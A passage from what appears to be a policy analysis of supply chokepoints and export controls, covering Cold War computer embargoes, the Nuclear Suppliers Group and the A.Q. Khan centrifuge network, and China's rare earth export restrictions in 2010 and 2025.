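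The American company Cray delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year between 1976 and 1984. Supercomputers were large, came from few suppliers and needed the maker's help for years, so officials could keep track of individual machines. In 1985, the CIA found no computer in the Soviet Union that matched a Cray-1. This is what we would expect if the controls worked, although Soviet designers also struggled to build their own supercomputer.

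Even this control weakened, because officials had defined a supercomputer by a fixed speed of 100 million calculations a second. Experts expected desktop machines to pass that speed in 1991, and the number of sites to police would then have grown from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The 1991 panel favoured a threshold that rose with the technology, perhaps covering a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines.

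The panel proposed that controls on most computer products should expire automatically, after as little as two years for cheap ones, but that governments should license each piece of chipmaking equipment for as long as it existed. Such equipment stayed useful after the chips it made had become common, and a country without it would struggle to build its own industry. Today's controls on chipmaking machines are based on similar reasoning.

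Fewer firms made production equipment than personal computers, yet the Soviets acquired thousands of pieces of it and, if the Office of the Secretary of Defense was right, gained the most from it. The comparison therefore supports only part of the argument that input controls succeed when supply is concentrated. The control on personal computers was pointless because supply was dispersed. Concentrated supply made a control on production equipment worth having, but the Soviets still acquired a great deal of it, and each machine mattered more because it could make many chips.

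### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Two companies in CoCom countries made one of the most damaging illegal sales of the 1980s. In late 1983 and early 1984, the Soviet Union acquired several nine-axis milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk of Norway provided the electronic controls and software that let the machines cut complex shapes. The 1991 National Academies panel judged that Soviet yards used the machines to mass-produce quieter propellers for submarines and surface ships, making the vessels substantially harder for the United States to track.

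No foreign competitor had undercut the embargo, and the Soviets did not have to learn to make the machines themselves. Member governments already had the power to control the suppliers. Listing the producers was not enough when two of them were willing to sell and their governments failed to notice. The Soviets also needed only a few machines, whereas a few diverted microchips would have achieved very little.

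The sale became public in 1987, two months after the National Academies had called for a narrower and more cooperative system of controls. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. A 1988 law barred companies convicted of similar sales from exporting to the United States for two to five years. Wallerstein and Snyder think the affair ended any serious chance that the Reagan administration would relax its policy. It therefore helped prolong controls on low-end goods unrelated to the machines Toshiba had sold.

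### Controls or central planning?

When the CIA explained the Soviet lag in 1985, it began with central planning and did not list Western export controls among the causes. Factories neglected quality to meet quotas, and managers gained little by risking a new product. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work. Design institutes sometimes produced plans that factories could not build. Officials also worried that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

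The 1987 panel agreed that these problems were deep-rooted. It thought even an influx of Western technology was unlikely to close much of the gap while the West kept innovating, and that reliance on outdated imports might have widened it. Soviet weapons offer some evidence for this view, since many of those in service were as modern as their Western equivalents even though the embargo also applied to military industry. Defence projects had the best staff and materials and could override the usual obstacles to innovation. But they also had first claim on stolen technology, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning.

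Others gave imports more credit. A 1983 intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in computers and microelectronics since the early 1970s. In its 1985 assessment, the CIA also predicted that complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap for a time. If imports helped, blocking them must have had some effect, though the Yerevan plant is a reason not to assume that every blocked purchase would have worked.

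Attempts to quantify that effect were unconvincing. Pentagon studies estimated that access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year and force the United States to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion in response. The 1987 panel questioned these figures, and the Defense Department refused to provide the data behind them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. In the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the panel still called multilateral controls an appropriate policy, which is consistent with its doubts because a control can be worth keeping even if it causes only a small part of the lag.

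Changes in the late 1980s also suggest that controls were not the main cause of the Soviet lag. The Defense Department rated the United States ahead in 13 of 20 military technologies in 1986 and in 15 of 20 in 1990, even though foreign supplies of many controlled products were growing. The comparison is inexact because the later list splits materials into two fields and drops nuclear warheads. CoCom had also tightened its rules on production equipment. Still, if the embargo had been the main thing holding Soviet industry back, easier access to Western chips and computers should have helped it catch up.

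Soviet planning probably caused most of the lag in computing, and export controls probably added a further delay that nobody has measured well. The embargo may have hurt Soviet computer users more than Soviet computer makers. As Western personal computers became available and Soviet organisations gained more control over their spending, demand for Soviet-made machines fell steeply. The National Academies computer panel thought much of the domestic industry might collapse if its customers could buy abroad.

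## Uranium enrichment and reprocessing: a few suppliers and the A.Q. Khan network

While CoCom was losing its hold on computers, many of the same governments were trying to stop the spread of uranium enrichment and reprocessing. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing that material as the most difficult step in building one. Enrichment raises the proportion of the rare form of uranium that weapons need. Reprocessing separates out the plutonium that has formed in spent reactor fuel. A country with neither technology has to get its weapons material from another supplier, so exporters guard both more closely than ordinary reactors. Both also have civilian uses, so a buyer can ask for a plant without mentioning weapons.

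### Seven governments in London

In the 1950s and 1960s, countries could in practice buy enriched uranium only from major nuclear powers such as the United States and the Soviet Union, because enrichment plants were enormous and few other countries could afford one. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that this gave the sellers some control over their customers' nuclear activities. From the 1960s, the gas centrifuge, a smaller and cheaper way to enrich uranium, weakened that control. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared demand would exceed its capacity, and this gave its customers another reason to want their own plants.

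The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required international inspection of nuclear exports but did not discourage exporters from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of goods that a country could sell only if the buyer accepted inspections. The list left out technology, meaning designs and know-how. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so the committee's members worried that France would undercut them.

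In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, then chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced exporters over a large public conference, probably because a small group would be easier to manage, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The seven founders of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada.

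Although France held only one of the seven seats, it had a lot of bargaining power because West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without it. It insisted that the group decide by consensus and leave existing contracts alone. French officials said the result would be the "least common denominator", and American officials accepted this so that France would join.

The guidelines the group agreed on in late 1975 called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They covered the know-how for running a centrifuge plant but not dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Officials knew about this gap at the time. George Vest, who handled the negotiations for the State Department, also told Kissinger that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology on its own.

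The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew to 14 members within a year or so, then stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about what to do next. It resumed regular meetings in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme, and adopted guidelines for dual-use goods in 1992, as the group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* records. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* lists 48 members and describes the group as a voluntary association.

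### Two cancelled French sales

South Korea decided in December 1974 to pursue nuclear weapons in secret, and the next year it negotiated to buy a small reprocessing plant from France. The United States put most of its pressure on the buyer, threatening to withdraw its troops from the Korean peninsula and end its help with civilian nuclear power. An American document published by the National Security Archive shows that $249 million in credits for a power reactor was also at stake. France told Washington that it would not object if South Korea cancelled.

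Richard Cleary, in another chapter of Sokolski's book, dates the cancellation to December 1975, but the American ambassador was still reporting on his efforts to persuade the South Koreans in a cable of 14 January 1976 (US Department of State 1976). Either way, South Korea gave up the plant quickly. Cleary attributes this more to its military and economic dependence on the United States than to the diplomacy itself. Having a single foreign supplier helped, since Washington did not have to block rival offers, but a buyer less dependent on American troops might have refused.

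Pakistan was a buyer of that kind. It had lost a war with India in 1971 and distrusted American promises. It began talks with a French company about a reprocessing plant in 1973 and continued with the purchase despite a personal appeal from President Ford and an offer of 100 fighter aircraft. The United States did not use all its leverage. Kissinger said in 1976, "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia." France eventually proposed a version of the plant less useful for weapons, and cancelled the sale in 1978 after Pakistan refused it.

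The restriction succeeded in cutting off Pakistan's access to plutonium. In a study dated 26 April 1978, the CIA thought that losing the reprocessing plant would sharply reduce the odds of a Pakistani nuclear explosion. But Pakistan had already found a substitute for plutonium, having enriched uranium for the first time on 4 April.

West Germany's deal with Brazil showed that even a small group of suppliers could fail to act together. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and neither Ford nor his successor, Jimmy Carter, could persuade it to cancel. The enrichment process worked poorly, and the reprocessing plant was delayed and never completed. Brazil later mastered enrichment through a separate, secret programme. By mid-1977 both France and West Germany had said they would stop exporting reprocessing plants. The suppliers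 had become more united, but by then Pakistan no longer relied on them.

### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in May 1972 at a Dutch laboratory that served Urenco, an enrichment consortium founded by British, Dutch and West German partners. Within a week he had visited Urenco's plant at Almelo, which he was not cleared to enter. In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges and left him alone with them for 16 days, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had already written to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help.

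Dutch intelligence had been watching Khan since soon after he was hired. In October 1975 his employer moved him away from enrichment work, and that December he left for Pakistan with copied designs and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. American intelligence officials later twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him, so they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not received a proper summons.

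The list of companies was probably worth as much to Pakistan as the designs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had been set up to restrain the very few countries that could sell a complete enrichment plant, but Pakistan sought parts, which many ordinary firms could make. It had begun buying from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975, and in 1978 and 1979 British officials discovered its attempts to buy dual-use electrical equipment, which the trigger list did not cover.

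Nearly 100 companies is still few enough for governments to watch. Many were in countries that belonged to the group or soon joined it, so its members could have agreed earlier to license the parts as well, as they did in 1992. Until then, the United States informally pressed other members to block particular sales to Pakistan. This gap resembles the exemption for cold tablets in the American ephedrine law, because in both cases officials could have reached the sellers but the rules did not require them to.

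The United States also became less willing to punish the buyer, Pakistan. It cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment plant, but within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter offered Pakistan $400 million. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

### From customer to supplier

Around that time Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services were watching him as a buyer and missed the change. Laufer reports that Iran probably received its first centrifuge parts in about 1989 and had received more than 2,000 components and partly assembled units by 1995. Some were old stock that Pakistan no longer needed.

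Libya bought more. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200, and in 2000 it ordered parts for 10,000 of a newer model. Transfers to North Korea are harder to date, but Khan later admitted to them, as Yourish and D'Souza reported in *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

By then the network could have parts made in countries that had never had an enrichment industry. In December 2001 Khan's chief lieutenant signed a $13 million contract with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company, for 25,000 components. The company later said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia's prime minister denied that anyone in the country could make complete components for a nuclear bomb, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*. He may well have been right, but the buyer needed only some of the parts from Malaysia. Laufer puts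 Libya's full order at about a million parts, so SCOPE's contract would have covered about 2.5 per cent. The supply network also ran through Turkey, South Africa, Switzerland, Singapore and South Korea.

In October 2003 authorities intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned cargo ship carrying Malaysian-made parts for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later and disclosed its foreign purchases. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. In March a container of centrifuge parts that had been aboard the ship reached Libya anyway, and the Libyans warned that more might follow.

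### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that Khan has distracted people from a larger problem. Kemp says nearly all countries can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. If so, even perfect export controls would not stop a determined government. He thinks policy should focus on why states want nuclear weapons, which some seek out of fear of a neighbour and others for status.

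His evidence is a history of about 20 national programmes. In the chapter for Sokolski's book, he counts 14 that developed, without foreign assistance, a centrifuge suitable for making weapons material. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives 13, but the difference hardly affects the argument. Programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a basic centrifuge ready for mass production. Most of that work took place in the 1960s and 1970s, with worse tools and less published information than engineers have now.

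Kemp also thinks Khan's help served his customers poorly. The design Khan took from Urenco was advanced and hard to make, and his information was incomplete. Pakistan had to compromise so much that its centrifuge performed worse than those independent programmes usually built. Kemp suspects that Pakistan would have moved faster on its own. He finds only two countries, Iraq and South Africa, where foreign help was good enough and early enough to speed up the work, and both got it from experienced German engineers.

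The phrase "without foreign assistance" needs qualifying, because most of these programmes started with some existing knowledge. The basic modern centrifuge came from a Soviet project staffed partly by captured Austrian and German scientists. They went home in 1956, and within a year their knowledge had reached the United States, West Germany and the Netherlands. The American government hired one of them to reproduce the machine, then released his reports between 1958 and 1960 because it doubted that the design had much potential and found it awkward to classify a foreigner's work.

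In 1954 the United States stopped a German company from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015). In 1960 it persuaded other Western governments to classify their centrifuge research. Documents at the National Security Archive show that by then American officials recognised that secrecy could protect only the latest advances. New programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and Kemp finds that almost all of them used the published reports.

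These programmes are therefore good evidence that a country can build a centrifuge without a friendly supplier, but much weaker evidence that it can invent one unaided. Most of the countries were also industrialised or had large scientific establishments, so extending the result to nearly every state requires further argument. A list of known programmes also tends to omit small secret ones that failed. Kemp's conclusion may still be right, since the reports remain public and engineering has improved everywhere, but his 14 cases support it less directly than one would expect from so many.

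### Delays and failed programmes

Kemp does not want to abolish controls. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he accepts that they limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to a weapon. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reads him as saying that controls delay a country but are not a lasting barrier. The delay can be useful if diplomats act during it. South Korea's leaders dropped the purchase of a plant in 1975, and they might have found it harder to give up the plant once it was finished.

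Controls can also reveal a programme by forcing a country to buy on the black market, where intelligence services may already be watching the seller. American intelligence learned about Libya's programme mainly from Libya's dealings with Khan, whereas it missed Soviet centrifuge plants for 34 years. Kemp therefore warns that closing the black market may push the next country towards a home-grown programme that nobody notices.

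Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, more directly challenges the idea that nuclear weapons are now easy to build. He counts 17 serious national projects to build a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years. If access to technology were the main obstacle, later projects should have been quicker.

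Hymans blames management. The early projects mostly left technical decisions to scientists and engineers, while many later ones had rulers who interfered, promoted loyalists and demoralised the staff. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium. Libya is his clearest case. It had money, a design and a supplier, but when IAEA inspectors came to remove its equipment, they found much of it still in the original packing crates. China is an awkward case for him because it built a bomb in nine years under Mao, which he attributes to a project leader who, unusually, protected the experts from politics.

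The count is small, and it treats every project that a government shut down as unsuccessful, whatever the reason. But export controls do not easily explain the pattern, because the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, when the controls were weak and the Nuclear Suppliers Group went years without meeting. Hymans and Kemp disagree less than they first appear to, because Kemp measures the time taken to develop one machine and Hymans the time taken to develop the whole weapon. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that running a research programme is still hard, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own institutions. Neither thinks that a short list of suppliers was the main obstacle.

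### Did outside help save time?

The available dates allow only a rough comparison, because few of them mark the opening of a working plant:

| Programme | Outside help | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of programmes with known dates (Kemp) | None, apart from published reports | 25 months, give or take 11 | Basic machine ready for mass production |
| Australia, from 1965 | None, apart from published reports | Almost 6 years | Small set of working centrifuges |
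| Soviet Union, 1953–57 | Captured foreign scientists | About 4 years after perfecting the machine | First plant |
| Pakistan, 1975–78 | Urenco designs and European parts | 32 months after first purchases | First enriched uranium |
| Pakistan, 1975 to mid-1980s | The same | About 10 years | Enough material for a weapon |
| Iraq, 1981–91 | German engineers, among others | Nearly 10 years | Tiny amounts of enriched uranium |
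| Libya, 1997–2003 | Khan's designs and parts | 6 years | No working plant |

Pakistan's 32 months falls within the range for programmes that Kemp counts as unaided, though Pakistan had reached a later milestone by then. So stolen designs did not make Pakistan dramatically faster than other countries. They may still have had a large effect by letting a country with little industry keep pace with richer ones. Checking this would require knowing how long Pakistan would have taken alone. Australia's slow progress is a poor guide, since its team never had more than six people.

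A country can import designs and parts without gaining the ability to organise the work. Libya had no plant after six years of deliveries, much as a complete set of Japanese equipment had not produced a successful memory factory in Yerevan.

### Why a leak of know-how lasts

Once Khan left the Netherlands, the three governments behind Urenco could no longer decide by themselves who had its designs. Urenco's share of the enrichment market had not changed, so a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) calculated that week would have shown no loss of concentration. Within about 15 years the designs had probably reached Iran, and Libya and North Korea followed.

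A factory that sells to traffickers does more limited damage than a leak of designs. If one of the nine ephedrine factories had sold directly to traffickers, officials could have regained control by closing it or stopping the sales. Closing Khan's laboratory would not have recovered the designs he had already passed on. The problem would be worse with stolen AI model weights because they are ready to run.

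The release of the American reports around 1960 was an even more lasting loss than Khan's theft. The US government misjudged the value of a design, and its later secrecy could not undo the publication. Concentrated know-how remains an effective chokepoint only if every holder protects it all the time, including holders who do not think it is worth protecting. The practical skill that Libya lacked is harder to leak, but a government can acquire it with time and competent managers.

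After 2003, inspectors could remove the crates of equipment from Libya, and orders to the Malaysian factory could stop. The drawings were harder to control, because handing over one set does not prove that nobody kept a copy.

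## China's rare earth restrictions in 2010 and since 2025

China's lead in processing rare earths has been much harder to copy than centrifuge designs, which spread after one employee copied them. The restrictions in 2010 and 2025 both gave China's customers a strong reason to try. When shipments to Japan stopped in 2010, buyers coped so well that the threat came to seem empty. When China began licensing exports in April 2025, carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to get magnets, and some temporarily closed plants. The second restriction was more disruptive even though China's share of the world's rare earth mining had fallen by more than a quarter since the first.

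### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements with very similar chemistry. They are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine are uncommon. The International Energy Agency estimates in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that magnets account for about 95 per cent of rare earth consumption by value. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with some dysprosium or terbium, which belong to the scarcer "heavy" group of rare earths, to improve performance. These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, data centres and weapons.

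A separation plant splits mined ore into the oxides of single elements, which takes between 100 and 1,000 steps because the elements are so alike. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, mix the metals into alloys and make the magnets. China's share differs from stage to stage. The earlier figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) briefing *Rare Earth Materials in the Defense Supply Chain* (2010), and the later ones from the IEA.

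| Stage | China's share around 2010 | China's share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 97% | 60% |
| Separation into oxides | 97% | 91% |
| Metals | almost 100% | no separate figure |
| Alloys | 89% | no separate figure |
| Neodymium magnets | 75% | 94% |

The mining figure for 2024 covers only the elements used in magnets. For all rare earths, China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69 per cent, according to Shelby Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey. China's share of mining fell on either measure, while its magnet share rose. The magnet share alone added about 5,600 points to the HHI in 2010 and about 8,800 in 2024.

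The United States once carried out every stage of rare earth production itself. According to *China's Rare Earths Industry and its Role in the International Market* (Levkowitz and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2010), loans from state-controlled banks kept unprofitable Chinese mining companies in business through the 1990s, and their exports pushed down world prices. Mountain Pass, the Californian mine that had led the industry, closed in 2002. The next year Magnequench, a magnet maker, shut its American plant and moved the equipment to China.

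### The stoppage of 2010

China had limited its rare earth exports with quotas since 2005. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent. The cut lowered the total quota from nearly 50,000 tonnes in 2009 to about 30,000 in 2010, as *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) notes. By then, the prices of some elements had risen almost 500 per cent from their 2009 levels.

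In September 2010, a Chinese trawler reportedly struck two Japanese coastguard vessels near islands that both countries claim, called the Senkakus in Japan and the Diaoyus in China. Japan detained the captain. Japanese companies then reported that China had stopped shipping them rare earths. Japan released the captain the day after those reports, but Chinese customs officers held back shipments for almost two months.

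China has always denied ordering the stoppage. Its commerce minister suggested that exporters might have halted sales because of their own feelings about Japan. This is hard to believe, since all 32 licensed exporters stopped on the same day and ten of them were foreign companies. Japan's economy minister, Banri Kaieda, said that "in reality there is an export ban" (China Economic Review, *China resumes rare earth exports*). His ministry surveyed 152 firms in October. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi 2018) reports that 66 replied, and that all 31 of those that traded in rare earths described some difficulty. About a third said Chinese customs had refused their export licences. The unanimity is striking, even though firms with blocked shipments were probably the most likely to reply.

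The political scientist Iain Johnston doubted that there had been an embargo, because a real ban should have reduced arrivals of every kind of rare earth at every Japanese port, and the port data showed no obvious pattern. Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes (2021) answer that Japan normally imports so little by weight that one small ship, partly loaded with smuggled material, could cover much of its needs. A Japanese official told them that Chinese customs houses had differed in how they responded to the order. An informal instruction that customs houses enforced unevenly would fit both the survey and the port data.

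The stoppage may have helped to free the captain. If so, it worked through fear of a shortage, because one day is too short for a factory to run out of supplies. China had also suspended high-level meetings, so it is harder to judge how much the stoppage contributed. China gained nothing in the larger dispute over who owns the islands, which Japan in effect nationalised in 2012.

### How Japan coped

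Gholz and Hughes chose the 2010 episode because it was close to a best case for economic sanctions. One country controlled nearly all the supply, and Japan bought more than half of China's exports, so few other customers could have resold to it. They argue that estimates of the harm a sanction does to its target are inaccurate when they ignore how buyers and sellers adjust. Japanese companies adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm.

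Some companies had stocks. Santoku, a Japanese rare earths company, had kept a year's supply of waste from magnet grinding, which it could recycle if prices rose enough. During the crisis, its customers didn't use the waste but demanded that Santoku store two years' worth, which suggests that they weren't about to run out.

Other foreign buyers could buy from smugglers. Levkowitz and Beauchamp-Mustafaga estimated that a third of all rare earths leaving China were smuggled, so foreign buyers could get more than the quota on lawful exports allowed.

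Users also found that they could manage with less. Hitachi Metals, for example, developed magnets that needed less dysprosium. Seaman (2012) reports that Japan imported 28,500 tonnes of rare earths in 2010 but only 6,100 in the first half of 2012. He put the country on course for a 67 per cent fall, though doubling the half-year figure gives 57 per cent. He attributed the fall largely to a weak economy and the 2011 earthquake, and only partly to companies' own efforts, so it was larger than the amount companies had learned to do without. The IEA credits Japanese policy after 2010 with a smaller but lasting reduction of 30 per cent. Fadinger, in *Trade and industrial policy in supply chains*, finds that China's restrictions prompted so much innovation by foreign users that the restrictions may have helped the industries they hurt.

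New mines opened too late to defeat the embargo, though they often get credit for it. In 2010 the owners of Mountain Pass did not expect full production until 2012. Lynas, which mines rare earths at Mount Weld in Australia, reported a tripling of output in January 2014. The mines did reduce China's share in later years. By 2015 Australia, India, the United States and Russia together produced about 17 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to *Opportunities for plasma separation techniques in rare earth elements recycling* (2017).

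The same article records that some prices rose tenfold within a few months in 2011. Shipments to Japan had resumed by then, so the quotas and panic buying probably raised prices more than the stoppage did. Prices then fell steeply, which helped users but badly hurt anyone who had borrowed to open a mine.

The United States brought a complaint about the quotas to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought their own. According to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a panel ruled in March 2014 that the quotas and export duties broke WTO rules, rejecting China's argument that they conserved resources and protected the environment. The Appellate Body upheld the main findings that August, and China had until 2 May 2015 to comply.

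The legal remedy took three years and did not help China's new competitors, which had been selling into a market where the quotas kept supply short. Molycorp, the company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in June 2015. Lynas survived because Japanese investors rescued it.

Japan was more willing than the United States to pay for other suppliers. Vekasi's figures for import concentration, converted to the usual HHI scale, start at roughly 8,000 for both countries in the years before 2010. Japan's fell to about 4,000, while America's fell only to about 6,000. She concludes that political pressure did more than quotas or prices to make Japan diversify. But Japan also used far more rare earths, so it already had more reason to diversify.

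Import records can also make a country look less dependent than it is. Shelby Johnston notes that the rare earth compounds the United States buys from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia come from raw materials produced in Australia, China and elsewhere. Even Japan's progress in reducing its dependence has partly reversed. *Lessons from Japan's efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* cites a Japanese think-tank's estimate that China again supplies around 70 per cent of Japan's needs.

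Gholz and Hughes make a good case that the 2010 stoppage did Japan little damage, but they concede that China may never have been committed to it. The stoppage was deniable and aimed at one country, and smuggling was common in the trade. It is therefore a weak test of what China could do with formal export controls that applied to every buyer.

### The licences of 2025

On 4 April 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) began requiring export licences for products containing seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium (*Announcement No.18 of 2025*, 2025). The ministry relied on China's export control law and its rules for dual-use goods, and did not repeat the conservation argument that had failed at the WTO.

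Exports of the seven elements, and of magnets containing them, fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers cut production, and a few stopped it temporarily. China then granted enough licences for exports to recover over the following months. The worst of the shortage therefore lasted about as long as the stoppage of 2010, so duration cannot explain most of the difference in harm. The new rules covered every destination, so buyers could not simply buy through a neighbouring country. They also applied to finished magnets, for which producers outside China had only 6 per cent of the market.

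On 9 October China added five elements to the list, including holmium. The IEA called the addition of holmium particularly significant because many magnet makers had been switching to it since April to avoid the elements already under control. American officials had similarly closed off a substitute when they added sodium permanganate to the list of cocaine chemicals. China also announced controls on processing equipment and on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. Under the notice translated by CSET (2025), a foreign exporter would have to give the next buyer a declaration of compliance.

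Most of the rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, but China suspended the October package in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Nobody therefore knows whether Chinese officials could have traced small amounts of material through other countries' factories. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is probably an upper limit, because manufacturers would save scarce magnets for their most valuable products, as German industry did with ball bearings.

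The suspension was to last until 10 November 2026. The day before it was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027 and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules have stayed in force throughout, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In late 2025 the American government said that China would issue general licences, which would in effect end the April controls. USGS (2026) found that by December only selected exporters had received them.

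Evidence on how much the rules restrict exports is mixed. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that China exported about a quarter more magnets than normal after the truce. In January 2026 China tightened its controls on dual-use goods bound for Japan during a quarrel over Taiwan, but Japan's magnet imports were well above their usual level. These high volumes may partly reflect customers rebuilding their stocks while they can. Prices suggest the licences still restrict exports. The IEA (2026) reported that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. If traders could export freely, they would buy in China and sell in Europe until most of that gap disappeared.

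### Why more mines did not help

In 2021 the United States was a large producer of rare earths but still depended on foreign suppliers. It mined about 42,400 tonnes but made only 120 tonnes of compounds and metals, and it exported nearly all of what it mined because it had almost no processing capacity. American mining reduced China's share of mine output but did not give magnet makers another source of separated oxides. The dominant-supplier formula should therefore use the supplier's share at the most concentrated stage that the buyer cannot avoid.

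The mines could also do little to replace China's supply of some of the elements it chose to license. Mountain Pass is rich in light rare earths but, as the GAO observed in 2010, has no substantial amounts of heavy ones such as dysprosium.

After prices collapsed, investors had little reason to build the later stages of the supply chain. For critical minerals in general, the IEA finds that refining plants outside China cost between 20 and more than 150 per cent more to build and, on average, about 50 per cent more to run. China's separation plants supply cheap materials to the country's magnet factories, which give them a large market nearby. A newcomer at either stage has to find partners for the other stages.

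Much of the missing know-how is practical. According to the IEA, it includes data on how the elements behave during separation and experience in making magnets to industrial specifications. China has tried to keep this knowledge at home. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that it banned the export of its processing and refining technologies in 2023. In April 2010, the GAO reported industry estimates that rebuilding an American supply chain could take up to 15 years. Fifteen years later, in April 2025, the United States still lacked a complete one.

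### How long the position may last

Some analysts expect buyers to escape again. Human Progress, a website optimistic about markets, treats 2010 as proof that innovation and new suppliers can quickly undermine this kind of leverage. Changes in refining give this view some support. New American projects and higher output in Malaysia reduced China's share of refining from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) projects a share of 70 per cent by 2035 if planned projects open on time. American production of compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 in 2025.

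BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, stresses how small the new refining capacity still is. The outlook for magnets is worse. The IEA expects demand outside China for the magnet elements to grow by 50 per cent by 2035 and compares it with what producers there are planning:

| Stage | Part of 2035 demand outside China that existing projects would meet, with planned expansions | Output outside China in 2035 if announced projects also open |
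|---|---|---|
| Mining | about 50% | over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | about 25% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Metals, alloys and magnets | well below 20% (magnets) | about 18,000 tonnes |

If all these projects succeed, producers outside China will still mine almost three times as much as they can turn into magnets. Filling the gaps at every stage would take about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining and a third for magnets.

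Customers could afford to pay more for magnets made outside China. Tripling the price of rare earths, for example, would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. But each carmaker would still rather buy cheaper Chinese magnets while it can, which is roughly what happened after 2011. Governments are now doing more to prevent a repeat. The American government has bought 15 per cent of MP Materials, the present owner of Mountain Pass, to help it expand into refining and magnets, according to Industrial Info. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals of all kinds in 2025, four times as much as in 2023, though they have spent much less than they promised.

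Stockpiles would give protection sooner. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of exposed imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. A stock of that size would have covered the worst months of both 2010 and 2025. It would not help for long if a supplier withheld magnets for several years, but China has not yet done that to any country.

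On these figures, China's dominance will probably weaken in refining over the next decade and last longer in magnets. Much depends on whether new producers can get the machinery. One important process for making heat-resistant magnets needs equipment that only one supplier outside China sells, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. The suspended October package includes some of China's controls on processing equipment, so if the suspension ends on 10 January, new producers could find it harder to buy the machines they need to compete.

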